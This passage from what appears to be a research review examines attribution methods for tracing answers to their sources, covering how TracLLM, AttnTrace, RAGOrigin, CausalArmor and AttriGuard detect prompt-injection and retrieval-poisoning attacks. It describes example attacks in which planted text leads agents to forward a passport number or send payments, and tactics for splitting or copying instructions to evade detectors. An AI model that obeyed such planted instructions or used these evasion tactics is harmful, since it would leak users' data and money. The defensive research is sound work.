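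Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, even if it had no causal effect. Several results from earlier sections are therefore evidence only of plausibility. These include TokenShapley's success at finding the passages that people had marked, and the survey in which practitioners preferred explanations based on BERTScore.

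If the text that caused a statement doesn't support it, the statement may well be false. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They showed the model its own answer with only the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model separated its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better than when it saw the whole context.

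### When the model already knows what the document says

A document may support an answer that the model could have given without it. Trinh and colleagues studied this case by teaching models the content of some documents and comparing attributions before and after.

They fine-tuned (further trained) three base models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on a collection of cybersecurity documents from WMDP, a benchmark about potentially dangerous knowledge. With no documents in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the fine-tuned models had clearly learned something relevant.

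Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages. Three come from the training documents and three from a collection the models never saw during fine-tuning. A search program found candidates using the question and its correct answer, and GPT-4o picked the most relevant. The researchers shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one readable document, with a label recording where each part came from.

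They ran ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM on both versions of each model and defined four measures:

- **Base-model score.** This combines how much of the context's accuracy gain the top k passages recover alone with how much of it disappears without them. It is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a method needs both to do well.
- **Consistency.** This is the agreement between a method's rankings on the base and fine-tuned models. It takes the share of passages that the two rankings have in common in the top 1, the top 2 and so on, and weights these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
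- **Preservation score.** This is the harmonic mean of the base-model score and consistency.
- **Source separation.** This is the share of passages for which the scores correctly reveal whether the passage came from the training documents.

The table shows consistency and the base-model score for k = 1.

| Method | Consistency, Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Base-model score, Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
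|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

TracLLM had the best base-model score in seven of the nine combinations of model and k, but its rankings were among the least consistent. The base-model scores may be noisy, since on Llama, TokenShapley's top two passages recovered 59% of the accuracy gain but its top three recovered only 30%. Both components of the score are divided by the gain from the full context, so if that gain is small, a few questions can change the score a lot.

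Trinh and colleagues give no baseline for their consistency figures, but their formula yields about 0.31 to 0.33 for two random orders of six passages, depending on how one treats ranks after the sixth. Llama's 0.36 to 0.43 is only slightly higher, so the methods put the passages in a largely new order after fine-tuning.

It is less clear that the new knowledge caused the reordering. Trinh and colleagues don't report what happens after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which might also reorder six passages with similar scores. ContextCite deletes passages at random and sets many scores to zero, so it might rank them differently on a second run, even with the same model.

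In the source separation test, no method did much better than chance, which is 0.5 because half the passages come from each source. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. To convert AttriBoT and TokenShapley scores into labels, the researchers labelled a passage as new if it received at least a sixth of the total score, and as already learned otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared a passage's score with how well the model could produce the response without any context. Other thresholds wouldn't have helped much, because the scores of new and already learned passages overlapped almost completely on the two 8B models.

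These results are weak evidence about whether the methods work, because the test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no passages. Removing a new or a familiar passage may therefore have little effect, so even a perfectly accurate removal score could be low for both. The labels also record only where a passage came from, not whether the model used it or whether it contained the fact needed to answer the question.

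### Does a supporting document deserve a high score?

Trinh and colleagues treat low consistency as a failure because they want a passage to keep its score even when the model has the same knowledge in its weights.

But fine-tuning produces a different model. If the base model relies on a passage and the fine-tuned model doesn't, a correct removal score has to change. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM did shift towards lower values after fine-tuning. A method therefore gets a worse preservation score for detecting that a passage has stopped mattering.

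Ju and colleagues similarly warn against inferring that an attribution method must be unreliable if its scores change when the model's prediction doesn't. They trained a film-review classifier in two parts. The first selects 20% of the words in a review, and the second predicts from those words alone. They then changed about 10% of the words in each review while keeping its meaning and the prediction the same. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version for which the classifier based the same prediction on entirely different words.

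Other researchers define low scores as correct in such cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that if a model writes a statement from what it learned in training, context attribution should not credit any part of the context. They note that the resulting low scores for supporting documents may seem unintuitive. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) evaluates models' own statements about which information influenced them, and counts crediting a text that had no measured influence as a false attribution. A method that met Trinh and colleagues' standard could make this error.

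Their practical concern is still justified. A familiar passage and an irrelevant one can both score near zero, so a program that discards low-scoring passages could throw away evidence a reader needs. They are also concerned about SelfCite, which uses removal effects to reward a model for its citations.

Two further checks largely remove the ambiguity without changing the score. The analyst can run the model with no passages to see whether it already produces the answer, and can check whether the passage states the answer. These checks make it easy to distinguish a passage that supports an answer the model already produces from an irrelevant one.

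To give a passage credit for knowledge that the model also has, one can treat the stored knowledge as an extra segment. If either the stored knowledge or the passage is enough for the answer, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, like any two redundant segments. Trinh and colleagues' experiment comes close to providing the necessary measurements, because the base model approximates the fine-tuned model without the stored knowledge. The passage adds 1 on the base model and 0 on the fine-tuned one, which averages to 1/2. For most deployed models, however, nobody has a version that lacks only the relevant knowledge.

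### Editing the text instead of deleting it

A model may read the answer in a passage that it could have done without, so a low removal score doesn't prove that it answered from memory. To distinguish these cases, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the passages instead of deleting them. They took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original one.

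Six models answered a set of factual questions with five retrieved passages each, and 1.2% to 15.7% of their answers came from memory, depending on the model. Even when Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, it usually followed the edited passage instead of its memory (191 of 220 cases, or 87%).

Removal scores did poorly at identifying answers that the models gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.51. They explain that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, while changing a value means the answer must follow either the passage or the model's memory.

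The best detector compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and its AUROC averaged 0.79. But it mainly detected whether the model could give the value correctly without the passages. For the values that Qwen2.5-7B could already give, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65. A program that checked whether the passages supported the answer did no better than chance.

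Editing can also show which of two parts of a prompt the model relies on. In the Tuesday example, moving the dinner to Wednesday shows whether the model follows the planted line, which leave-one-out can't do. Only a model that relies on the honest evidence will change its answer after this edit.

An edit creates a conflict that the original prompt didn't have, though, and how the model resolves it may depend on the edit. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested, gave both values and objected to the source in about a quarter of all cases. The edit also has to cover every copy of the value. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers left the passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

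## How well does attribution find text planted by an attacker?

To test whether attribution can trace an attack, researchers plant texts themselves and count how often a method finds them. They start from an output already known to be wrong or harmful, for example because a user reported it, and look for the segments that caused it. Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, call this task context traceback. Screening programs, by contrast, look for attacks before the model has produced a bad output.

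Most tests use either prompt injection, where the planted text is an instruction, or knowledge corruption. In knowledge corruption, the attacker adds false passages to a document store so that a model that retrieves them gives a wrong answer the attacker chose. Researchers usually measure precision, the share of reported segments that the attacker planted, and recall, the share of planted segments that the method reports.

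### How TracLLM searches a long context

TracLLM returns K segments, where the investigator chooses K. It works as follows:

1. Split the context in half, then split the halves, and so on until there are more than K groups.
2. Treat each group as a single segment and score it, for example by its Shapley value.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2. Stop when every group that remains contains one segment.

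With 200 segments and K = 5, TracLLM scores eight groups of 25 segments in the first round and at most ten groups in each of five later rounds. At 20 random orders per round, this takes about 1,000 evaluations, compared with about 4,000 for 20 random orders of all 200 segments. The prompts also get shorter because TracLLM leaves discarded groups out of later rounds.

TracLLM also changes the Shapley value. It averages only the largest fifth of a group's marginal contributions, rather than all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that most orders are uninformative about a text that works only in combination with others. Such a text contributes nothing when it is added before the texts it depends on, so including those orders lowers its score.

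In the Tuesday example, the planted line A adds 1 in two thirds of the orders, so the largest fifth of its contributions averages 1. B and C each add 1 in only a sixth of the orders, so the largest fifth for each includes some zeros and averages (1/6) / (1/5) = 5/6. The table compares these scores with the ordinary Shapley values and adds two other simple cases.

| Segment | Shapley value | Average of the largest fifth |
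|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1 |
| B and C, each | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Each of five segments that work only together | 1/5 | 1 |
| Each of five copies, any one of which is enough | 1/5 | 1 |
| Each of ten copies, any one of which is enough | 1/10 | 1/2 |

The scores for A, B and C add up to 2.67, although the total effect is 1, so they no longer divide the credit. That is acceptable for an investigator who wants a list of suspect segments. Repeating a line up to five times doesn't lower the score of any copy, and a segment that contributes to only one of several routes still gets a high score. The change raised the precision of TracLLM's Shapley scores from 0.78 to 0.90 on one set of questions with five false passages each, but it made little difference on injected instructions.

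The change also makes the scores more sensitive to noise. If removing an irrelevant segment shifts v up or down at random, the ordinary average approaches zero as the number of orders grows, but the average of the largest fifth stays positive because it keeps only upward shifts. For normally distributed noise, this average settles at 1.4 standard deviations. Averaging the largest fifth can also give a high score to a segment that usually makes the output less likely, as long as the segment makes it more likely in a fifth of the orders.

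Finally, TracLLM runs the search three times, once each with leave-one-out scores, single-text scores and the modified Shapley scores. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, because they tend to be smaller, and then gives each segment the highest of its three scores. A segment that scores well on any one measure can therefore reach the final list.

### When the search is guaranteed to succeed

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible segment in two idealised cases. In one, the model produces the output only if all the segments in some set are present. In the other, it produces the output if and only if at least one segment in the set is present. The proof uses Shapley values and requires K to be at least as large as the set.

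A group with no responsible segment never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. A group that contains a responsible segment has a positive value, because it changes the output when it is added last if the output needs all the responsible segments, or when it is added first if one is enough. At most K groups can contain a responsible segment, so all of them survive each round.

This holds for exact Shapley values, but estimates from random orders can miss a responsible group. With 20 random orders and five responsible groups, a given group gets no credit about 1% of the time. An analyst could avoid this by computing the values exactly, which takes up to 1,024 evaluations for ten groups.

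The Tuesday example fits neither case. The answer doesn't require a whole set of segments, because no single segment is necessary. Not every segment in the set can produce it alone either, because B and C work only as a pair.

Suppose the search puts A and C in one group and B in another. The group with A and C produces the answer by itself, and B's group never changes it, so B's group scores 0 by all three measures. The search may then discard B along with the irrelevant text, and without B, C has no effect either. The investigator would find the attacker's line but might wrongly conclude that deleting it will change the answer.

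Wang and colleagues infer from their proof that it is hard for an attacker to plant text that both works and escapes TracLLM. The proof supports this only when nothing except the attacker's text could lead the model to the output.

### Five copies in a long document

For the main test of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues took 100 documents from each of three datasets, whose average document lengths ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in each document. They then split the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five most influential. For knowledge corruption, they added five false passages per question to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, then retrieved 50 texts for each question. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

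| Method | Precision, injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds per output | Precision, false passages (Natural Questions) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Single-text score | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

TracLLM's recall on MuSiQue was only 0.77, but it couldn't have been much higher. Some of the inserted instructions spanned two passages, so there were about six planted passages and only five places on the list.

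Leave-one-out did badly because deleting any one copy leaves the other four in place. It still beat random guessing, which would give a precision of about 0.05. ContextCite had 500 random removals, more than its usual 32 to 256, but a copy affects the output only when the other four are missing, which happens in about 31 of the 500.

Shapley values scored low mostly because they were estimated from few random orders. Wang and colleagues used only five for the injected instructions, to keep the computation similar to TracLLM's. If each of five copies is enough by itself, only the first copy in each order gets credit. With five orders, an average of 3.4 different copies get credit, so the expected precision is about 0.67, almost exactly what they measured on MuSiQue. With 20 orders, the same calculation gives 0.99. The measured precision rose to 0.95, slightly above TracLLM's, but the computation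 took 1,876 seconds, so TracLLM's advantage over the Shapley value in this test is speed.

The single-text score was as precise as TracLLM on MuSiQue and about a hundred times faster. Each copy of the instruction produces the wrong answer on its own, so its score doesn't depend on how many other copies there are. The method is fast because the model reads 100 words at a time instead of more than 11,000. The model never gave the chosen wrong answers on these documents without the attack, so the honest text was unlikely to score as high as the planted instructions. Even ranking passages by their similarity to the output gave a precision of 0.72, the same as ContextCite, presumably because the planted instruction contains the answer.

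So the main test provides little evidence about whether TracLLM's more elaborate search is worthwhile. A harder test would include attacks with a single planted text and attacks whose planted texts work only in combination. It would also include legitimate passages that support the same output, as in the Tuesday example, and bad outputs that no planted text caused.

### Fewer copies and texts that need each other

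Wang and colleagues ran the first two of these harder tests. Averaged over the datasets, the recall of the two methods was:

| Planted texts | Injected instructions, single-text score | Injected instructions, TracLLM | False passages, single-text score | False passages, TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

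TracLLM did better with fewer copies, when leave-one-out also becomes useful. The difference was much larger when the output depended on two planted texts together. In that test, the single-text score found only 14% of the planted texts in the prompt injection attacks and 36% in the knowledge corruption attacks, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. The model was GPT-4o mini, and Wang and colleagues measured how many words and phrases each new response shared with the original, rather than using the model's probabilities. TracLLM therefore doesn't need access to probabilities, at least for short answers like these.

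The TracLLM paper also measured how often attacks succeeded after the five highest-ranked passages were deleted. With three planted instructions per document, the success rate on MuSiQue fell from 77% to 3%. With three false passages per question, it fell from 50% to 7% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA. Little of the attack's effect remained, since the model gave those wrong answers 5% of the time on Natural Questions and 17% on HotpotQA without any attack. For someone repairing a system, this result is more useful than precision because it shows that deleting the reported text usually stops the bad output.

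If an attacker plants more than K texts, the investigator can delete the first K texts found, check whether the output persists, and search again. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average, found 80% of the instructions and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. As with leave-one-out, repeating the search can also reveal genuine evidence that the attacker's text had masked, if the first deletion didn't remove that evidence.

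### Using attention instead of probabilities

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reduced the computation by using attention weights. Each of a model's attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can read. Averaging the weight that the output gives to a segment's tokens is a fast way to score the segment, but two things make the average unreliable. Most of the informative weight falls on a few tokens, such as full stops, so the other tokens dilute it. And if several planted texts could each cause the output, they share the same total. Five tokens with equal weight can each receive at most a fifth, just as five copies of a text that could each cause the output alone have a Shapley value of a fifth each.

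AttnTrace deals with both problems:

1. Keep a random 40% of the segments and delete the others.
2. Give the model the instruction, the remaining segments and the original output. Average the attention weights over all layers, heads and output tokens.
3. Score each segment by the average weight of its five highest-weighted tokens.
4. Repeat this for 30 random selections and average the scores, counting 0 when a segment is absent.

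When the full context contains five copies of the same text, a copy included in a random selection appears alongside 1.6 others on average, instead of four.

Under the same conditions as the TracLLM tests, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.99 on MuSiQue and took 22 seconds, while plain average attention had a precision of 0.77. On HotpotQA, where the attacker had planted false passages, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM and 0.75 for plain attention. AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, reached 0.87 on MuSiQue but only 0.66 on HotpotQA. When two planted texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace found 98–99% of them, a slightly larger share than TracLLM for false passages and the same share for instructions.

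An AttnTrace score doesn't measure how much the output would change without a segment. An investigator who needs to know that still has to delete the segment and run the model again. Wang, Geng and colleagues did so for twelve models, with three planted texts per question:

| Model | Recall, injected instructions | Attack success before and after deletion | Recall, false passages | Attack success before and after deletion |
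|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 60%, 0% | 0.97 | 42%, 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 62%, 0% | 1.00 | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 51%, 0% | 0.99 | 76%, 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.88 | 59%, 3% | 0.93 | 42%, 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 69%, 3% | 0.90 | 51%, 11% |

Precision was about 0.54 to 0.71 for these models, which is close to the maximum. AttnTrace always reported five texts, but the attacker had planted only three, so precision on the false passages couldn't exceed 0.6.

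The attention weights of GPT-5 and the other closed models aren't public, so the researchers gave each model's answers to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention weights instead. The high recall shows that a small proxy model can trace the output of a much larger one. But Llama followed the planted instructions 77% of the time, more often than GPT-5 did, so the results don't show what happens when an attack works on the large model but fails on the proxy. The newest model in the table is GPT-5, so the table doesn't cover any models released in 2026.

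TracLLM and AttnTrace always return K segments, even if nobody has planted anything, so they can't determine whether a document contains an attack. Wang, Geng and colleagues therefore passed AttnTrace's top three segments to DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions. DataSentinel flagged every document of this length as malicious when given the full text. With only the three segments, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks, depending on the type.

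### Finding false passages in a document store

After a knowledge corruption attack, the false passages have to be deleted from the document store, not just from one prompt. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents itself as the first work on finding them. Its method, RAGForensics, starts from a user's report of a wrong answer, then retrieves texts in batches and asks a language model which are poisoned.

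Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, note that some planted texts may rank just below the ones the model read. If the operator deletes only the texts in the prompt, the next search can retrieve the others. Their method, RAGOrigin, therefore also tests lower-ranked texts. It sorts the stored texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in blocks, usually of five. It stops once half of the blocks tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. For example, if the first block of five reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search ends with ten candidates.

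RAGOrigin then gives each candidate three scores:

- the similarity between the text and the question, as the search program measures it
- the average log-probability per token of the question, given the text
- the average log-probability per token of the wrong answer, given the question and only this text

A proxy model, Llama-3.1-8B by default, computes both log-probabilities. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then clusters the candidates into two groups by average score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

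Only the last of the three scores measures a text's influence on the answer, and it is a single-text score. The other two measure how closely the text matches the question, and an attacker's text has to match closely for the search program to retrieve it. RAGOrigin is therefore partly a detector of texts that look like attacks. The clustering also always produces a high-scoring group, so someone has to establish separately that poisoning caused the wrong answer.

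Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on GPT-4o mini, with five planted texts per question and five retrieved texts in each prompt. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin classified 97–100% of the candidate texts correctly. It was equally accurate on Natural Questions when GPT-4o answered the questions, and it also worked with a proxy model of only half a billion parameters. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs. After the researchers deleted the texts RAGOrigin flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

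RAGForensics was nearly as accurate when the planted texts led to a specific wrong answer. But when the planted texts made the model refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the planted instructions also misled the language model that RAGForensics uses as a judge. RAGOrigin's proxy model also processes the planted text, but RAGOrigin uses only the probabilities the proxy assigns and doesn't prompt it to judge the text.

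Wang, Geng and colleagues later compared both methods with AttnTrace. The table shows precision when each method reports five texts. In the last column, the attacker split an instruction into four texts that work only when they appear together, and GPT-4o mini gave the answers.

| Method | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | False passages (Natural Questions) | Texts that work only together (MuSiQue) |
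|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

RAGOrigin matched or beat AttnTrace when each text was enough by itself, and took less than half the time. It did much worse when the texts depended on each other, as expected of a method that scores them separately. The test in the last column is somewhat artificial because the researchers removed the user's instruction after finding that current models mostly resisted the attack when it was included.

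RAGOrigin and AttnTrace both report that tracing stays largely accurate against attackers who expect it. But each method's developers designed the attacks themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders trying to defeat the method.

### Finding the planted words inside a passage

An attacker may change only one sentence of a long passage in a document store, so deleting the whole passage would also remove honest information. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method for finding the exact characters the attacker changed. RAGCharacter records every prompt. When someone reports a bad answer, it hides suspicious stretches of text in the recorded prompt and runs the model again to test whether the answer depends on them.

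The researchers tested the method on six models, two sets of questions and five families of attack, and report the best overall balance between finding the planted characters and not marking too many others. Hiding a stretch of text is a form of removal, so its effect can be concealed if other text in the prompt has the same effect. Recording prompts is useful with any method, because an investigator needs the exact text the model read to rerun it.

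PromptLocate, which shares an author with AttnTrace, uses a detector to look for injected instructions. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on the MuSiQue documents, it marked about 1,170 tokens on average, about 1,090 of them harmless. They suspect that the detector fails on long documents because its developers trained it on shorter ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well PromptLocate works on shorter texts.

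### Hidden instructions in a paper and glue on a pizza

Researchers have also traced text that they didn't plant themselves. The newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers at 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, for example in white or tiny letters, to get favourable reviews from language models. Wang, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini review an online paper with such an instruction, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the proxy, took 36 seconds to rank the segment with the hidden instruction first among more than 180. They didn't report whether GPT-4o mini still recommended acceptance without that segment, so the test doesn't show how much the instruction had changed the review.

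The other case involved no attacker. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which places AI-written answers above search results, advised a user whose cheese was sliding off a pizza to add glue to the sauce. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. Wang and colleagues downloaded 303 comments from the Reddit discussion and ran TracLLM on them with Llama-3.1-8B and K = 1. TracLLM picked out the joke, which recommended an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue.

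This shows that context traceback can find an innocent source of a bad answer as well as a planted one. But it is a reconstruction. Google's system used a different model, and the 303 comments may not have been the text given to that model. The case was also easy, because the advice was so unusual that searching the comments for "glue" would probably have found the joke too.

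## Can attribution tell a hijacked agent from one doing its job?

An agent that can send emails or transfer money needs a check before it acts. Unlike tracing an attack afterwards, this check can't start from an output known to be bad. Some recent defences use attribution to measure, before each consequential action, how much that action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text, such as web pages and tool results.

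### Comparing the request with each tool result

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply leave-one-out to an agent's next action. Their defence runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. The segments are the user's request and the separate tool results, while the system prompt and tool descriptions stay in place. For a proposed action Y, the score of a segment X is

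Δ(X) = [log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)] / number of tokens in Y

The division by length, which MExGen also uses, allows one threshold to work for short and long actions. CausalArmor flags a tool result S if

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the developer sets. With τ = 0, the defence flags any tool result that supports the action more than the request does. A larger τ also flags results that come close.

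Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number. Removing the user's request hardly changes the probability that the agent forwards the number, because the user never asked for that, while removing the email makes forwarding far less likely. The email therefore gets a much higher attribution score than the request.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities this test needs, so Kim and colleagues compute them with a proxy, Gemma-3-12B. When there are three tool results, the proxy scores the action in five contexts, which it can process as one batch. The earlier evidence for proxies came from ordinary questions, but Kim and colleagues also tested proxies on attacks. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught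 nearly all.

If the test flags a tool result, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. The agent then chooses its action again. Kim and colleagues evaluated the whole procedure on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. The table averages attack success over three styles of injection.

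| Agent | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 0.5% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 0.2% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |

PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, stopped about as many attacks as CausalArmor. The low attack success rates therefore show that CausalArmor cleaned the malicious text, but not that it left harmless text alone. The evidence on that is indirect. Without an attack, CausalArmor made the agents 22–30% slower and PromptArmor made them 78–144% slower, so CausalArmor probably cleaned much less. But the two stronger agents also completed 6–7 percentage points fewer of their harmless tasks with CausalArmor.

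In DoomArena, the second benchmark, an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue in response. CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacking model adapts to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's scores, so this result is weaker evidence of how well CausalArmor would stop an attacker who knows how its test works.

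Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could spread an instruction across several tool results so that none of them scores highly. The tactic fails if the action requires every part of the instruction, because leave-one-out then gives every part a high score.

Copying the whole instruction into two tool results is a greater threat, because both copies score about 0. The user's request also scores about 0, so when τ = 0, whether CausalArmor flags anything depends on noise. A positive τ would catch both copies, but it would also flag more innocent text. Scoring sets of tool results together, which Kim and colleagues suggest for future work, should help with copies too.

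### When the agent's own reasoning carries the instruction

An agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning can stay in the context for later steps. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user tells the agent to read a file of landlord notices and follow the instructions in it. The file contains a notice of a rent increase. It also contains an injected notice saying that the file is only a preview, and that to see the rest the agent must send a payment that includes another person's account number.

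The defence removed the notice from the file, but the agent had already written that it had to make the payment. The agent then looked up the account number and sent the money.

For attribution, the reasoning had become a second copy of the instruction. Suppose the probability of the payment is 0.90 with the injected notice and 0.85 without it, because the reasoning is still there. Removing the notice therefore lowers the log-probability by only 0.06, even though the agent would never have considered the payment without it.

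CausalArmor therefore also replaces all the reasoning written after the flagged tool result with a placeholder. On average across the tests, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with this step and 1.75% without it. But CausalArmor hides the reasoning only after flagging a tool result, so this step can't help if the reasoning has already pushed the tool result's score below the threshold. An analyst could instead delete the tool result and all later reasoning as one segment, but the score would then also include the effect of any sound reasoning in those steps.

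Reasoning can also change the agent's decision, not just repeat what the agent read. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the decision is already determined when an agent reads an injection. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to that point and let the agent continue from the same context four or eight times. The variation in outcomes is entirely between contexts if each context always leads to the same choice, and entirely within contexts if the agent obeys half the time in every one.

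Differences between contexts accounted for 91% of the variation when Qwen3-8B acted without step-by-step reasoning, and 62% when it reasoned first. Jia and colleagues then restarted the agent partway through its reasoning on the banking tasks, using contexts in which it had made each choice at least once. The first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% accounted for 62%.

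An agent that reasons can therefore follow an injection in one run and ignore it in the next, even with the same prompt. If the recorded reasoning is kept in place, a removal score explains only the final step of that run, not how likely the injection was to succeed. Reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents either, since it lowered attack success for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

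### Weakening the instruction but keeping the information

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any instructions, and an agent often needs those facts to do what the user asked. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only the text's power to direct the agent, then tests whether the agent would still propose the same action.

AttriGuard uses a language model to rewrite the outside text. By default, it turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into ordinary sentences. It also turns instructions into statements about what the text says, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent then chooses its next action again, using the rewritten text instead of the original.

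If the rerun produces an identical tool call, AttriGuard allows the original call. If the rerun uses the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the rerun doesn't use the tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

AttriGuard's test is a rough check of how much higher the call's log-probability is with the original text than with the rewritten text. It doesn't compute this difference, but checks whether the agent still makes the call in the rerun. The difference resembles a leave-one-out score for all the outside text at once, except that the text is replaced instead of deleted. Because all the outside text is replaced together, copies of the same text in different tool results can't mask each other's influence, but the test doesn't identify which tool result was responsible.

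The agent's past actions stay fixed in the rerun, because otherwise the two runs could differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. He and colleagues define an action to include any reasoning the agent wrote. If the agent adopted an attacker's goal in its earlier reasoning, that reasoning stays in the rerun and may lead the agent to make the harmful call again.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and none of four standard styles of injection succeeded. Without a defence, the most effective style succeeded 33% of the time on Gemini and 22% on Llama. They also simulated an attacker who knew the defence, saw its decisions and could make 200 attempts per case. This attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. Under the same conditions, the attacker succeeded in 82% of the Gemini cases against MELON, a defence that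 reruns the agent without the user's request.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Looking for more information is a plausible part of many tasks, so the agent didn't need an instruction to visit the site and still made the call after the rewriting.

### A transfer to Alice

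Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool. The transfer depends on the tool's result, but the user chose the recipient.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audits the defences with 24 cases of this kind. Six involve sending money, and the rest involve sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event or adding a user to Slack. In one version of each case, the user supplies a required value, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplies it. Both versions have the same user permission, value, action and intended effect. For comparison, Ahad and colleagues also scored an unauthorised action of the same kind, such as a transfer to Mallory.

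They used a score like CausalArmor's, the support from the user's request minus the support from outside text. A lower score is a stronger sign of an attack.

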